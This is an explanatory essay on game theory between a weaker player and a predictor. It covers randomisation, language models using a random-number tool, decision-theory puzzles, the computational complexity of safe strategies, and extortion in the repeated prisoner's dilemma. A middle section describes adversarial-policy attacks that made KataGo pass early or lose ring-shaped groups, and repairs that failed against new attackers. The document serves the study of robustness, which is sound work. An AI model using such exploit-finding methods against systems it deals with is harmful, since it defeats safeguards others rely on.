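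Foster then gave the models a tool that returned random numbers, and all six now closely followed the probabilities stated in their instructions. They had more trouble when they had to choose the probabilities themselves, in a version of matching pennies where one outcome paid the model up to eight times the basic prize. In equilibrium the model should still choose each action half the time, whatever the size of that prize, because its probabilities depend on the opponent's incentives. Without the tool, the models chose the action with the largest prize at least 95% of the time, and 96% of the human subjects in an earlier experiment had done the same.

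With the tool, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna came close to equilibrium. Against the other four models, an opponent could still earn about 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff, partly because those models didn't always use the tool. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of its decisions when the prizes were balanced, but in only 7% when one was larger.

A random device doesn't help a player who ignores it when she sees a more tempting option. Divination may be one way to get people to follow one. In *Divination: A New Perspective*, Omar Khayyam Moore (1957) described how the Naskapi, caribou hunters in Labrador, held an animal's shoulder blade over hot coals and read the cracks and burnt spots as directions for the hunt. Without the ritual, hunters might keep returning to places where they had succeeded, and the caribou might learn to avoid those places. Moore suggested that the bones broke this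 habit by sending hunters in directions unrelated to their past hunts. If so, the ritual could work even though the hunters trusted it for different reasons.

The hunters can easily keep the direction secret from the caribou. It is less clear that the direction was random, because the diviner prepares the bone, holds it over the fire and interprets the marks, and may find in them what he already expects. Randomizing would also help only if caribou respond to where people hunt, and not just to food and weather. Moore's hypothesis is attractive but has little direct evidence behind it. He relied on earlier descriptions of the practice, not on counts of how many animals the hunters found with and without it. Critics have disputed his account, including Vollweiler and Sanchez (1983) in *Divination: "Adaptive" from Whose Perspective?*

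### When randomising doesn't help

Randomising can be worse than not randomising against action prediction, even with a perfect coin. In the hiding game, a predictor that sees the result of the draw finds the object every time. If the weaker player uses the safe mixture, she then loses 3 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.5 instead of 0.75. She would lose only 1 by always hiding the object on the Right.

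She may not know whether the draw is secret. Suppose the predictor sees it with probability *s* and otherwise knows only the odds. With the mixture, she then loses 0.75 + 0.75*s* on average, which is less than the 1 she loses by always hiding on the Right only if *s* is below one third. If she thinks a leak is more likely than that, she should always hide on the Right.

A predictor can also penalise a player for randomising. In Newcomb's problem, one box holds $1,000, and a predictor puts $1 million in a second, closed box only if it expects the player to take just the closed box. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Robert Nozick, 1969) stipulates that the predictor leaves the closed box empty if it expects the player to decide by something like a coin toss.

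Without this rule, a player could exploit a predictor that acted on her more likely choice. If she took one box with a probability of 51% and both with a probability of 49%, she would always get the million, plus $490 on average. Under Nozick's rule she gets only the $490. The predictor only has to know that she will toss a coin, not how it will land. A lender that turns away anyone whose behaviour it can't forecast applies a similar rule, so better randomness would not help an applicant.

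Philosophers have also argued about whether a coin is worth paying for. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Allan Gibbard and William Harper, 1978) discusses the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there, because Death's appointment book contained a correct prediction of where he would go. If he decides on Aleppo, he has reason to think that Death will be there and wishes he had chosen Damascus, and the reverse happens if he decides on Damascus.

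Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) adds a coin whose result Death can't foresee, and the man can pay a small fee to use it. Suppose Death predicts people's unaided choices correctly 99% of the time. The man then has a 1% chance of surviving if he chooses for himself and a 50% chance if he lets the coin decide, so paying looks like an easy decision.

*Causal decision theory* nevertheless advises against paying for the coin. This theory judges an act by what it would cause, and takes as given whatever the act can't change. Death has already chosen a city, so the man must start from some probability *x* that Death is in Aleppo. Under the theory, he survives with probability *x* if he goes to Damascus, 1 − *x* if he goes to Aleppo, and one half if he uses the coin. Either *x* or 1 − *x* is at least one half, so one of the cities looks at least as good as the coin, and going there is free.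 Ahmed concludes that the theory is false, since anyone should prefer to play hide-and-seek against someone who can't predict them.

A defender of causal decision theory can reply that the coin doesn't make Death move, and that whichever city Death has chosen, the man could have gone to the other one for free. That is true, but nearly everyone who declines the coin dies, while half of those who buy it survive. The disagreement disappears if the man can buy the coin before Death fills in the appointment book, because buying it then makes Death's prediction less accurate, so he should also pay according to causal decision theory.

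## Why can a limited reasoner often not find the safe strategy?

The weaker player can use a coin to carry out a safe strategy, but she must first know which probabilities to use. The minimax theorem proves only that the right ones exist. In the hiding game she can find them with a line of algebra, but finding them for fixed-bet poker took a large cluster of computers. In many other games, no one can calculate them.

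### Games that fit in a table

Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a win with rock scores 2 instead of 1. The weaker player's payoffs are then:

| | Predictor: rock | Predictor: paper | Predictor: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −2 | 1 | 0 |

Let *r*, *p* and *s* be her probabilities for rock, paper and scissors, and *v* the average payoff she wants to guarantee. Her problem is to make *v* as large as possible, subject to these conditions:

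- *p* − 2*s* ≥ *v* (in case the predictor throws rock)
- *s* − *r* ≥ *v* (in case it throws paper)
- 2*r* − *p* ≥ *v* (in case it throws scissors)
- *r* + *p* + *s* = 1, and none of the three is negative

This is a *linear programme*, because it only multiplies the unknowns by fixed numbers and adds the results. One condition per throw is enough, since if the predictor mixes its throws, her expected score is an average of the three cases. The solution is *r* = 1/4, *p* = 1/2, *s* = 1/4 and *v* = 0. Doubling the prize for rock means she should throw it less often, because the predictor also gains more from rock and she needs more paper to beat it. If she kept to one third each, a predictor that always threw rock would win a third of a point per round on average.

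The same method works for any two-player zero-sum game written out as a table. Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues note in *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* that linear programming finds the optimal strategies in *polynomial time*, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size.

### Games described by rules

The table is often too large to write out. Each row is a complete plan, with an action for every situation the player might meet. A game with 100 such situations and three options in each has 3¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, although its rules may fit on a page. Some methods, like the one used in the poker calculation, avoid writing out the table, but even these can be too slow.

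For chess and Go, we can state the difficulty exactly if we let the board grow. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein (1981), in *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n × n Chess Requires Time Exponential in n*, proved that deciding who wins from a given chess position is *EXP-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. Robson (1983) proved the same for Go in *The Complexity of Go*, under the basic rule against immediate recapture. Provably, no program, however clever, can solve an EXP-complete problem in polynomial time.

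Fortnow and colleagues study games in which both players choose once, simultaneously, and a *Boolean circuit* (a network of simple logic gates) computes the payoff. If each player's choice is a string of 100 bits, the circuit may have only a few hundred gates, but the full payoff table has about 10³⁰ rows. Computing the exact value of such a game is EXP-complete. *DValue for Boolean games is EXP-complete* (Ianovski, 2014) shows that the problem remains EXP-complete when the game is a single logical formula that one player tries to make true and the other tries to make false.

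An approximate answer is easier to find, though still hard. Deciding whether the value is clearly above or clearly below some threshold is complete for a class called promise-S₂ᵖ, where "promise" means that borderline cases don't count. In these problems, two rivals each submit a short piece of evidence to a fast judge, and the side that is right always has evidence that wins whatever the other submits. The class contains all of NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check, so a fast method for approximating these games would also solve thousands of scheduling and routing problems for which researchers have sought fast methods for decades. Fortnow and colleagues also show that approximating the value to within a given percentage, rather than a fixed distance, is probably harder still.

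A nearly safe strategy can be short to write down. If payoffs are 0 or 1, the weaker player can always get within ε of the value by choosing uniformly at random from a list of about ln(*n*)/(2ε²) actions, where *n* is the number of actions available to whichever player has more. With 2¹⁰⁰ actions and ε at 0.05, the list has about 14,000 entries and would fit in a small file, but she has no quick way to find out which actions belong on it.

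### Nash equilibria and PPAD

When the game isn't zero-sum, equilibria are hard to find even if the game is written out in full as a table of payoffs. Computing a Nash equilibrium from such a table is *PPAD-complete*. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved this for close approximations of equilibria with three or more players in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009), and Chen, Deng and Teng proved it for two players in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2009).

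A PPAD problem can be pictured as a building with a vast number of rooms connected by one-way corridors. Each room has at most one way in and one way out, and a short program computes where the corridors from any room lead. You start in a room with a way out but no way in, and must find another room that has only one of the two. Such a room must exist, because you can never return to a room you have visited, since its only entrance is the one you used before, and the building is finite, so you eventually reach a dead end. But you may have to walk through 2¹⁰⁰ rooms first. A fast method for finding Nash equilibria could be used to find such a room quickly in every building of this kind. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has ruled it out, whereas fast methods for EXP-complete problems have been proved impossible.

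These results are about the hardest cases as games grow without limit. They don't show that a typical game is hard, or how hard any particular game is, such as chess on the usual board. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, the standard method for finding two-player equilibria, is usually quick in practice, although it can take exponentially many steps on specially built games. A weaker player who only wants her security level doesn't need an equilibrium. In a two-player game given as a table, she can ignore her opponent's payoffs, assume the opponent will do whatever is worst for her, and solve the same kind of linear programme as before.

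### Strong Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Experiments with Go suggest that playing very well is not an adequate substitute for a safe strategy. Go has a safe strategy that doesn't need randomness, because both players see the whole board. But the game has about 10¹⁷² possible states, so nobody can compute that strategy.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. It learned by playing against itself, and its search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the way KataGo would. The attacking program instead predicted KataGo's replies using KataGo's own network, which it could run on any position but not look inside. KataGo was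 therefore worse at modelling its opponent, even though it was by far the better Go player.

Training the first attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing in such positions and trained a second attacker. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late. The second attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

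The attacker is otherwise a poor Go player. *Human games*, a set of game records from the project, includes a game in which one of the researchers, a novice, beat it convincingly. Yet the attacker beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals. Human experts also learned the ring trick and used it, without a computer's help, to beat KataGo and other top programs.

Wang and colleagues measure a program's *exploitability* by how much a best response could gain over the value of the game. Any successful attack sets a lower bound on it. Two perfect players who alternate colours each win half of their games, so a program that loses 97% of such a series is at least 47 percentage points below what it could in principle guarantee. This is exploitation by the first of the three baselines. By contrast, no opponent can win more than a tiny amount on average from the poker program Cepheus.

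Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of repairing the weakness. KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already tried the simplest, starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions containing the ring trick. The resulting network never lost to the original attacker, but the researchers then trained new attackers against it, and one found a quite different trick. In that trick, KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones as if it could capture one in return, although the rule against repeating positions forbids that capture. Wu added this trick and a newer version of the ring to the practice positions, and the researchers beat the next network with a bigger ring.

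For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat the current program and the program then learned to beat that attacker. The final program could beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, but newly trained attackers could still beat it. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. If the old design had caused the weakness, the new one should have removed it. The table gives the results against attackers trained for each program.

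| Defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds helped most. An attacker's win rate of 42% doesn't prove that the program falls below its guarantee, since an even score would be 50%. The attacker that had won 81% of its games won only 4% once the program examined 4,096 positions per move. But a superhuman program should hardly ever lose to opponents that depend on one trick. People found the variations that fooled it much alike and about equally easy to handle.

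Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that practises only against itself sees only the positions that its own style produces, and can keep a mistaken rule for judging groups of stones if neither side ever tests it. They found that defending against any fixed attack took relatively little computation, but discovering new attacks took 18 times as much as training the defence.

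A later design mixes the two kinds of network. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that this design greatly reduced the success of the ring attack, which had worked about 70% of the time on average. The result is encouraging, but the test used an existing attacker, and earlier programs had also passed tests like that. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* still includes circular groups among the things Go programs struggle with. The programs are still far stronger than people in ordinary play. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), when the world's top professional played KataGo in 2026, he received a two-stone handicap and extra time to make the match roughly equal.

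### How much bigger must the predictor be?

The Go attackers used much less computation than their victim. In theory, though, a predictor may need to be enormously larger than the player it predicts. The theory concerns *finite automata*, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. In each state the machine plays a set action, then moves to a state that depends on what its opponent did. The number of states measures how much the machine can remember.

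Suppose a weaker player and a predictor play a zero-sum game repeatedly, each using a finite automaton. The weaker player's automaton has *k* states and the predictor's has *m*. Each side chooses its automaton in advance, at random if it likes, and the payoff is the long-run average per round. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that if *m* is polynomial in *k*, even *k*¹⁰, the predictor can't hold the weaker player's payoff below the value of the single-round game in the limit as the automata grow. The same is true whenever (log *m*)/*k* tends to zero.

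Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found the exact point at which prediction becomes complete. Let the weaker player have |*I*| actions and the predictor |*J*|. As *k* grows, the predictor can push her down to what she could guarantee with a single fixed action, whatever the payoffs, if and only if

lim inf (log *m*)/*k* ≥ min(log |*I*|, log |*J*|).

The predictor's number of states, *m*, must grow roughly at least as fast as 2*ᵏ* in matching pennies and 3*ᵏ* in rock-paper-scissors. The predictor then does about as well as if it saw each action in advance, and she loses almost every round. Her average payoff doesn't drop suddenly at this threshold. In matching pennies, a predictor with about 1.999*ᵏ* states also wins nearly every round, although her average stays slightly above −1.

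*Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) proves that in matching pennies the predictor can need exponentially more states than the weaker player. Suppose the weaker player uses 20 states to repeat a secret pattern of 20 heads and tails. There are 52,377 such patterns, excluding those that repeat a shorter pattern and counting patterns that differ only in their starting point as one. To beat every pattern in all but finitely many rounds, the predictor needs a separate loop of at least 20 states for each, or at least 1,047,540 states in total. Each state the weaker player adds roughly doubles that number.

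She gets this protection only because the predictor doesn't know which machine she chose. A predictor that knows her machine can beat it with no more states than the machine has. Makarov shows that *k*² states are enough if the predictor knows everything about the machine except its starting state, so 400 would do instead of a million. The attackers in Go were in a loosely similar position, since they could query a frozen copy of the program they would face. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defender might keep updating its program while opponents are trying to learn its weaknesses.

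The automata results also don't cover how long the predictor takes to find the right pattern, which Neyman and Spencer leave open. A predictor that works through a million possible patterns may lose many rounds before it finds the right one, so a weaker player who expects to play only a few hundred rounds may be safer than the threshold suggests.

### Guarantees for reasoners with limited time

A weaker player who can't find the safe strategy can aim for a more modest guarantee, that no simple scheme will keep taking money from her forever. *Logical Induction* (2016) develops such a guarantee for a reasoner that must assign probabilities to mathematical statements before it has had time to prove or disprove them.

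Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain the idea as a stock market in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives the statement a probability of 50% must buy or sell shares at 50 cents. It is a *logical inductor* if, roughly, no polynomial-time trading strategy that risks only a finite amount can make unlimited profits from it. Suppose the reasoner always gives statements of some kind a probability of 50%, and 90% of them turn out to be true. A simple trader could make unlimited profits by buying those shares every day, so a logical inductor has to correct its prices eventually.

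An agent with good beliefs can still make bad decisions, because a predictor's behaviour may depend on the choice itself. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, give the example of an agent offered two options. One pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if a predictor expected the agent to take the 0.5, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that knew what each option would pay would also know which one it was going to choose, and would then prefer the other.

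Their agent learns from experience instead. It considers a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward, and holds an auction among them every round:

1. Each hypothesis bids up to the reward it promises, but no more than the wealth it has.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives whatever reward the agent gets.
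4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance, so that even one with a bad record gets another chance from time to time.

A hypothesis that recommends the certain 0.5 and promises 0.5 always breaks even. One that recommends the other option and promises 1 loses its whole bid every time it wins the bidding, because the predictor foresaw the choice. In one version of the scheme, the first hypothesis on the list receives an allowance of 1/*n* in round *n*, which adds up to about 14 over a million rounds. It must bid more than 0.5 to win, so if it is a bad hypothesis, the allowance covers only about thirty tests. The agent therefore takes the certain 0.5 in nearly every round.

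Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if one option always pays at least a certain amount, and the agent can identify that option efficiently, the agent's average reward will be at least that amount in the long run. In a game, this secures only what a single fixed action would guarantee, which in matching pennies is a loss every round. The theory also covers options with random payoffs. If one option is to let a coin the predictor can't see choose the action, that option averages zero in matching pennies, and the agent learns to do at least that well.

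The protection covers only the hypotheses on the agent's list. That list might include every hypothesis a computer can evaluate within a certain time, in which case the agent needs slightly more time than that. A predictor whose scheme takes longer to spot may keep winning. Neither theory limits how much the weaker player can lose before she learns, or how long learning takes. Their guarantees apply only in the long run, so an agent that lost its first billion rounds could still satisfy them.

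## Why does the guarantee protect so little when interests partly coincide?

When interests partly coincide, a safe strategy is often easy to find, but it may guarantee almost nothing. Suppose a predictor and the weaker player have $10 to divide. The predictor proposes a split, and if she refuses, both get nothing. Her security level is zero, because the predictor might offer her nothing. A predictor that expects her to accept any positive amount can offer one cent, keep $9.99, and still leave her above her security level.

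In the hiding game, the two players' guarantees add up to zero, and so do their payoffs, so the predictor can't get more than its own guarantee unless she makes a mistake. In the $10 game, the predictor's guarantee is also zero, because she might refuse every offer. Neither player's guarantee secures any of the $10, so something else determines how they divide it.

*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) explains that the minimax theorem still applies to each player separately. The weaker player's security level is therefore also the lowest average payoff an opponent can hold her to. In a zero-sum game, holding her to that level is also best for the opponent, but in a general-sum game the opponent may have to lower its own payoff to do so. That makes her worst case less likely, but it also gives the opponent something to threaten her with.

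### When equilibrium play isn't safe

In zero-sum games the weaker player's equilibrium strategies are also her safe ones, but this is no longer true when interests partly coincide. Aumann and Maschler (1972), in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, discussed a game of the following kind, in which the weaker player chooses the row and her payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
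| Top | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| Bottom | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action half the time and average 3. Both also have a security level of 3, but they need different mixtures to guarantee it.

| Her mixture | Her average against Left | Her average against Right | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium: Top half the time | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Safe: Top three quarters of the time | 3 | 3 | 3 |

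Her equilibrium mixture depends only on the predictor's payoffs. It makes Left and Right equally good for the predictor, which averages 3 either way. The predictor can therefore reduce her average to 2 by switching to Right, without lowering its own. Her safe mixture, by contrast, depends only on her own payoffs.

Game theorists have disagreed about which of the two a rational player should choose. According to Ismail's *Maximin equilibrium* (2014), John Harsanyi held that players should play safe, while Aumann and Maschler did not know what to recommend but leaned towards playing safe. Their reason is that the equilibrium gives her 3 only if the other player sticks to it, while playing safe gives her 3 whatever the other player does.

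When both players play safe, each has a reason to stop. The column player's safe mixture plays Left one time in four. If the weaker player expects that, she should always choose Top, for an average of 3.5. But a column player who foresees this will choose Left, and then she gets only 2. Only the equilibrium strategies give neither player a reason to switch.

Ismail also gives a counterexample to playing safe, which works with the payoffs above. It gives each player a third action, which pays its user nothing and costs the other player one cent, or pays both nothing if both use it. The new action is then the only safe strategy, because it guarantees 0 and any other strategy might lose a cent. Two safe players therefore get 0 each instead of 3, to protect themselves from an action that neither has any reason to take while the other keeps to the original actions. Eilon (1973), in *Further thoughts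 on the minimax principle*, concluded that the choice of strategy depends on the players' objectives, and that doing better than the safe payoff takes restraint and cooperation.

In the original game, without the third action, a weaker player who distrusts the predictor should probably play safe. The equilibrium offers her no more than 3 and could leave her with 2. But a predictor that knows her safe mixture will choose Left and average 4.5. Of the 7.5 they produce together, she gets only what she could have had from an enemy. (If she were sure that the predictor would choose its best response, she could choose Top 51% of the time. It would still choose Left, and she would average 3.96.)

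Safe play can also do much better than its guarantee. Hargreaves Heap and Seven describe a game with three actions each and outcomes ranked from 1 (worst) to 9. The only equilibrium without randomising gives each player 5, while two safe players get 6 each. If a predictor foresees a safe player's action and plays its best reply, the predictor gets 7 and the safe player gets 8. Across all symmetric games of this type, they found that neither pairs of safe players nor pairs of equilibrium players do better on balance.

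### Several equilibria

Many general-sum games have more than one equilibrium, and the players may prefer different ones. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going.

| | Predictor swerves | Predictor goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| She swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| She goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium she goes straight and the predictor swerves, and in another she swerves and the predictor goes straight. In a third, each goes straight half the time and gets 2 on average. These equilibria are not interchangeable, because if each player follows the one they like best, both go straight, crash and get 0, which is less than the 1 either could have guaranteed by swerving.

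Swerving is her safe strategy. A predictor that knows she plays safe goes straight, so it gets 4 and she gets only her security level of 1. Against an opponent that couldn't predict her, she might have averaged 2. The predictor has exploited her according to the second of the three baselines, even though the guarantee held.

But if the predictor is certain that she will go straight, its best response is to swerve, and she gets the 4. The advantage goes to whoever settles which equilibrium they play, so both sides may race to commit first. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that in two-player games, a leader whose strategy the follower sees before choosing can get at least as much as in the leader's best *correlated equilibrium* of the simultaneous game, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. In a correlated equilibrium,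 the players follow advice based on a shared random signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium.

### What threats can support in a long relationship

Repeating a game usually creates many more equilibria. In a single round of the *prisoner's dilemma*, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium of the single round is for both to defect. A player who always defects is sure of at least 1 per round, which is the security level.

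The *folk theorem* applies when the players meet repeatedly, the game has no fixed end, and the players care enough about later rounds. Some Nash equilibrium then produces any average payoffs that a pattern of play can produce, as long as each player gets more than their security level. Each player keeps to the pattern because the other threatens to hold them to their security level from then on if they depart from it.

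Both players could cooperate forever and average 3 each. But in another equilibrium, the weaker player always cooperates and the predictor cooperates in only 40% of rounds, so she averages 1.2 and the predictor averages 4.2. If she defects, she gets 5 at most once and then 1 per round. The folk theorem gives no reason to expect the equal outcome rather than this one.

When both players know how many rounds they will play, threats become less effective near the end. Hubáček and colleagues describe a version of the theorem for this case, which requires that each player have a single-round equilibrium that gives them more than their security level. The prospect of losing this extra payoff in the last rounds can then deter misconduct. The prisoner's dilemma has no such extra payoff, because its only single-round equilibrium gives each player exactly 1, which is their security level.

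A player who can commit to a plan for the whole series can get round this. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, 2022) gives an example in which the leader announces that it will defect in the first half of the rounds and cooperate in the second half, but will defect in every remaining round if the other player ever defects. Over 100 rounds, the other player's best response is to cooperate until the last round and defect only then. She earns 152 points and the leader earns 397, whereas each would have earned 300 if both had always cooperated. Defecting from the start would have earned her only 100, because she would have lost the leader's cooperation in the second half.

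Collina and colleagues use a linear programme to find how often each pair of actions should occur to maximise the leader's average payoff, while the other player averages at least her security level. That level enters the calculation only as the minimum the leader must leave her. In the prisoner's dilemma, the leader cooperates in a third of the rounds and averages about 4.33, while the other player averages 1.

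The leader needs to know the other player's payoffs to do this, which gives a predictor an advantage. Collina and colleagues prove that in some games, a leader that has to learn them from experience can't guarantee much more than half of what an informed leader would get by committing to the best strategy for a single round.

### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a simpler way to take an unequal share. Their strategies need no timetable and look only at the previous round. If the predictor uses one in a long prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, then whatever the weaker player does,

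predictor's average − 1 = χ × (her average − 1).

The 1 is the payoff from mutual defection. The predictor chooses the *extortion factor* χ (chi), a number above 1. With χ = 3, it gains three times as much as she does from any cooperation.

To enforce this ratio, the predictor adjusts how likely it is to cooperate after each round. It takes its own gain above 1, subtracts three times hers, and divides the result by 26. It then adds this to 1 if it has just cooperated, or to 0 if it has just defected. (Other divisors work too, from 13 upwards.)

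| Previous round | Its gain | Her gain | Its gain minus three times hers | Probability that it cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the predictor cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only she cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These adjustments must average zero in the long run, because the predictor's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. The numbers in the fourth column therefore also average zero, which means the predictor's average gain is three times hers.

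If she always cooperates, the predictor cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. Its average payoff is 41/11 (about 3.73) and hers is 21/11 (about 1.91). If she always defects, it soon stops cooperating and both average 1. Her best response is to cooperate every time, since she can raise her payoff only by raising the predictor's three times as much. She stays above her security level but gets only a quarter of the joint gain. As χ grows, the payoffs from her best response approach 4.33 for the predictor and 1 for her, the same limit as in the plan with a committed leader.

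The predictor only has to be right that she will keep adjusting towards whatever raises her score, and doesn't have to forecast any particular move. Press and Dyson also prove that she gains nothing by remembering more rounds than the predictor does.

If she thinks the predictor might change its strategy, she can also refuse to cooperate, which lowers both their payoffs, and hope that it reduces its demand. The game is then much like the division of the $10, except that she can refuse repeatedly. But as Press and Dyson point out, refusing won't help if the predictor has set its strategy and won't reconsider it.

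### Do people give in?

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment in which most people did not give in to extortion. Sixty students each played 60 rounds against a computer program, without knowing what kind of opponent they had. Some programs were extortionate, with χ at 3 or 1.5. Others were generous, and on average let the student do at least as well as the program. A student would have earned the most by always cooperating, whichever kind they faced.

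The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with the extortionate programs and in 67.7% with the generous ones. The extortionate programs still earned more than the students they played, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Against the stronger extortionate program, a student who reduced their cooperation rate by 10% lost about 1.1 cents per round and cost the program 2.9 cents. More than half of the students said afterwards that concern for equality had affected their decisions.

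This resistance weakens when people know they are facing a machine and have time to learn how it behaves. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar experiment with 256 students. The students played different numbers of rounds, and only some knew that their opponent was a computer. Extortion did better than generosity only when the students knew this and played 500 rounds. In that condition, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points per round, compared with 2.26 for the generous one, and by the last 100 rounds the students were cooperating with it about 76% of the time.

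Giving in makes sense against a program that can't respond to punishment, but a predictor that can respond could exploit this by acting as if it can't. A customer who deals with the same firm's software for years is probably closer to the 500-round condition than to the original experiment.

People also try to extort each other. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, cooperation broke down. Having more power also helps. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, stronger players who extorted earned an average of 27.1 cents and their partners earned 16.1. When the stronger players didn't extort, they and their partners each earned 22.1.

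### Making fairness the extortioner's best response

The weaker player may do better if she fixes her own strategy and leaves the extortioner to adapt. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, looked for strategies that make extortion unprofitable for the extortioner. They call a strategy *unbending* if an extortioner earns less the more it demands. One example is a generous strategy that enforces a relation of its own:

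3 − her average = 2 × (3 − predictor's average).

Compared with the 3 they would each get by cooperating, she always loses twice as much as the predictor. This relation and the extortioner's equation together determine both payoffs. The predictor's payoff now falls as χ rises, which makes the arrangement better for her than it sounds. The table lists the predictor's average payoff first.

| Extortion factor χ | If she always cooperates | If she is unbending |
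|---|---|---|
| Very close to 1 | 3.00, 3.00 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50, 2.25 | 2.33, 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.20, 1.40 |
| 10 | 4.13, 1.31 | 2.05, 1.11 |

A predictor that wants the highest payoff should therefore demand no more than an equal share. Until it does, she gets less by resisting than by giving in (1.40 instead of 1.91 at χ = 3). In Dartmouth's *What Math Can Teach Us About Standing Up to Bullies*, Fu compares this with a strike, in which workers may win concessions from a much more powerful employer.

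The two results differ in who adapts to whom. In Press and Dyson's, the extortioner's strategy is fixed and the weaker player adjusts, while Chen and Fu begin with a fixed weaker player and an extortioner who adjusts. When Chen and Fu let both sides adjust at different speeds, the weaker player could still bring about a fair outcome if she remained at least partly unbending. A predictor that expects her to give in after a hundred rounds can wait, but if it knows she never will, it does best by being fair. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) reports that unbending strategies also suppress extortioners in simulated populations, however much the extortioners demand.

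An extortioner that cares more about winning than about its own payoff has less reason to be fair. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, human extortioners who got a bonus for doing better than their partners kept extorting them, even though the partners paid to punish them.

Resistance can also push the weaker player below her security level. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player loses 3. Chen and Fu show that with payoffs like these, a player outscores any extortioner by using *win-stay, lose-shift*, which means repeating her last action if the other player cooperated and switching otherwise. At χ = 3, the extortioner loses about 0.52 per round, while the weaker player, using this strategy, loses only about 0.17. But she could have guaranteed herself at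 least 0 by always defecting.

AI agents that learn from experience are also vulnerable to extortion. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes agents that became easy to extort because they had learned to adapt to many kinds of opponent. When two agents that had learned to extort trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

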